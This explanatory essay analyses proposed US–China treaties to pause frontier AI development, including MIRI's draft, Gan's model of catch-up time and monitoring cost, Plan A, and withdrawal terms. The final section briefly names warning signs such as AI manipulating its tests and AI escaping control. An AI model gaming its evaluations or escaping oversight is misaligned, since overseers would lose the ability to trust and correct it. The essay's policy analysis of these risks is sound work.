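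Critics also worry that governments would misuse a system that tracks scientists and computers. MIRI concedes the danger but argues that the alternative is worse, because superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. This argument will persuade only those who think superintelligence is fairly near.

As drafted, the rules for inspecting suspicious sites would require consensus approval from a council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. Either government could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory. The Soviet Union had a similar protection under the Biological Weapons Convention. Each government would still have its spies and satellites, and inspectors would remain at declared sites, but a government with something to hide would benefit most from the veto.

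The draft may also be out of date. It relies on inspectors being able to detect the creation of a new model much more easily than forbidden research by an existing one. In August 2025, MIRI thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for the difficulty of detecting such research to matter much. By the following summer, AI companies were saying their models were nearly able to build their own successors. If the companies are right, inspectors would also have to watch how people use permitted models, and MIRI is unsure how hard that would be.

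### Countries outside the treaty

A treaty between the United States and China alone would postpone the problem. MIRI guesses that the next country would catch up within a couple of years. In a later post, MIRI proposes that countries that join could use members' computers and get help with the costs of monitoring. Countries that refused could not buy advanced chips or the machines that make them, and their existing chips would gradually wear out. Members could also ban imports of AI services from those countries and arrest researchers who moved there to continue forbidden work.

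Denying chips to outsiders is plausible, since the supply chain runs through a few countries and China is still struggling to reproduce it. The post cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as models for dealing with a country that defies the treaty, but these examples are less encouraging, since North Korea got the bomb anyway. By MIRI's own reasoning, one such failure with superintelligence would defeat the treaty's purpose.

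The threat of sabotage could also enforce restraint. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed this under the name "mutual assured AI malfunction". The sabotage could escalate from secret tampering to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. The two sides would not need to agree on limits, but each would have to track the other's progress without inspectors, and a false alarm could start a war. MIRI's draft also allows sabotage and military strikes, but only as a last resort, and members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after foreign missiles have hit its territory.

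### How long a rival needs to catch up

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that perfect verification is impossible and that a treaty should aim to make cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that complying is the better choice. How detectable and damaging it must be depends on how long a cheater needs to get ahead. The economist Li Gan models this in *Agreements Have a Clock*, with a leading country and a follower six months behind.

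The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Suppose that the leader stops. At first the follower still has plenty to copy and moves quickly, but it slows down as the gap closes and there is less left to learn. It therefore takes longer than six months to draw level. In a simplified version where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed,

catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

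where *u* is how much faster the follower was learning from the leader than from its own research when the leader stopped. If *u* is 3.9, about 80 per cent of the follower's progress came from the leader, and the formula gives 2. A six-month lead then lasts 12 months.

Gan took the 12 months from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Eli Lifland belongs, so this result is not a finding about China. Gan then worked out how much the follower must be learning from the leader for that judgement to be true, which is 81 per cent in the full model. If the real share is 41 per cent, a six-month lead lasts only 7.6 months, and if the follower relies entirely on its own research, it lasts about six.

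### Why the response window shrinks

During a mutual pause, neither side improves its models, so the gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months but research capacity doubles only every year, because extra chips bring diminishing returns. A follower that starts cheating late in the pause has much more computing power than one that starts early, and needs less time to reach the level at which the leader paused.

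Whether the follower cheats depends on the chance of being caught in time. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply. A country that cheats without being caught in time gets 3.2. If its rival catches it in time and restarts, it gets 1.0, the same as in an open race. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of being caught in time, *p*, satisfies

1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*) ≤ 2.5

so *p* has to be at least about 32 per cent. As the window shrinks, monitoring has to work faster to keep the chance that high, which costs more. Complying is worth only 1.5 more than racing to each country, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. Gan measures its intensity by how many times a month, on average, it would expose an ongoing violation. In the example, 1.5 buys an intensity of 0.056.

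| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Monitoring intensity needed | Will both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The cost becomes too high at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. Neither country has to cheat for the agreement to reach this point. Changing the assumptions moves the date considerably:

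| Change to the example | How long both countries have reason to cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both carry out the same safety research, and inspectors confirm it | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |
| A country needs two months to restart after catching a cheat | 10.9 months |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 months |
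| The rivals start level, and either needs a 12-month lead to win | 12.4 months |
| The follower is six months behind but has as much computing power | Not at all |

Shared safety research makes cooperation less dangerous and therefore more valuable, so both countries will give up more to preserve it. By 31.8 months, the figure in the third row, too little of the planned three-year pause remains for a country that cheats to catch up before everyone restarts, so the figure isn't really a breaking point.

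All these dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring without evidence, and nobody knows what they would be for real governments. The example also treats catching up with a paused leader as decisive. In the same model, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause does overtake the leader. But the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. If only reaching that AI first matters, the follower gains much less from cheating than the example assumes.

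The result also depends on how dangerous AI is assumed to be. If Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that full-speed development has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader at first fears a race too much to restart development, even after catching the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and about four months later monitoring becomes too expensive.

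Monitoring that is enough to deter cheating can still fail to stop a country that cheats anyway. If the chance of being caught in time is 32 per cent, a cheat has a 68 per cent chance of success. To cut that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, the two countries would need almost three and a half times as much monitoring as either is willing to pay for. A government that feared a single successful breakout above all else would want more monitoring than Gan's formula requires.

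The dates are less reliable than the general point that checks have to get faster as computing power grows. One possible remedy is in the draft treaty, whose council could limit the number of new chips. In Gan's model, the response window would stop shrinking if computing power stopped growing, but that would also leave fewer chips for the services people already use.

### Plan A and its five-year pause

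AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), published in July, is a scenario that recommends a much longer timetable to governments, called Plan A. Under Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, development continues slowly until AI matches the top human experts in 2035, and both countries then pause until 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in the scenario. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, one of the group, as wanting the change to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

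During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips, and training takes place only in audited data centres. Each side's research is open to the other, whereas MIRI would try to prevent the research altogether. Openness makes secret work easier to notice, but it also gives useful ideas to anyone who later decides to cheat.

A five-year pause is about three times as long as the basic agreement in Gan's example, so it would need cheaper monitoring, slower growth in computing power or a stronger fear of racing. It would also begin when AI was already as good as the best human scientists, so inspectors would have to make sure that nobody was using it to design better AI. MIRI wants to stop earlier partly to avoid that problem.

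The group nevertheless fears that pauses don't last, so Plan A is a compromise rather than a permanent halt. *A short summary of AI 2040* argues that a permanent halt would almost certainly collapse within a few years or decades, perhaps at a worse moment, and that the longer it lasted, the more likely someone would be to build superintelligence in secret. According to Semafor, supporters of faster development object to Plan A because they dismiss the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. The group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied, "We're not exactly de-growthers."

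Much of the equipment for Plan A does not exist yet. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo urged engineers to build verification devices and kits that would restrict existing chips to running models, not training them. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects this to slow China too, because so much Chinese progress builds on American work. Gan's model partly supports this, but in it a leader that stopped alone would still lose its lead after a year.

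### How an agreement would end

Wagman wants governments to agree in advance on the warning signs that would make them slow down, such as AI doing much more of its own research or trying harder to manipulate its tests. They would also need to agree on when to speed up again. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight treaties or groups of treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that ended once the parties had met a particular goal. Most set a length, a notice period for leaving, or both:

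| Treaty | Planned length | Notice needed to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years or so | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody has left |
| START, on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, 1991 | 15 years, with 5-year extensions | 6 months | Later treaties replaced it |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Extended once, but Russia suspended its part before the end |
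| Paris climate agreement, 2015 | No end date | 1 year, after the first 3 | The United States has given notice twice |

The Soviet Union never withdrew from the germ weapons treaty, because it could cheat without leaving. Under MIRI's draft, a country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips, and accept that the others might attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. A government facing those terms might also prefer to stay in the treaty and cheat, which is a reason to be wary of making withdrawal too painful.

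Finke recommends that members give only four months' notice before withdrawing, in case a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to compete and members need to respond before it can use them. The fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months. The United States gave a similar reason for leaving a treaty on missile defences in 2002, saying that it needed protection from terrorists and hostile states that the treaty did not cover. Finke would not include a right to withdraw if there were no serious competitor outside the agreement.

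The hardest part is defining success. MIRI suggests several conditions for lifting its restrictions, including an established consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence are effective and a record of solving such problems over many years. Finke thinks that such conditions would best reflect the real danger, but that governments would struggle to agree on whether researchers had met them. A fixed end date is much easier to check, but it isn't tied to safety, and companies could spend the final year preparing to race. Governments could instead wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but someone who wanted to prolong the pause might cause one on purpose.

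Finke proposes limiting training first and deciding later when to lift the limits. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for doing so, covering catastrophic misuse, severe disruption of society and AI that escapes control. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or end the agreement. An extension would also need the members' consent, so a government that wanted to resume training might only have to refuse. Finke suggests that the approval of some members could be enough, but the United States and China would presumably each insist that theirs be required.
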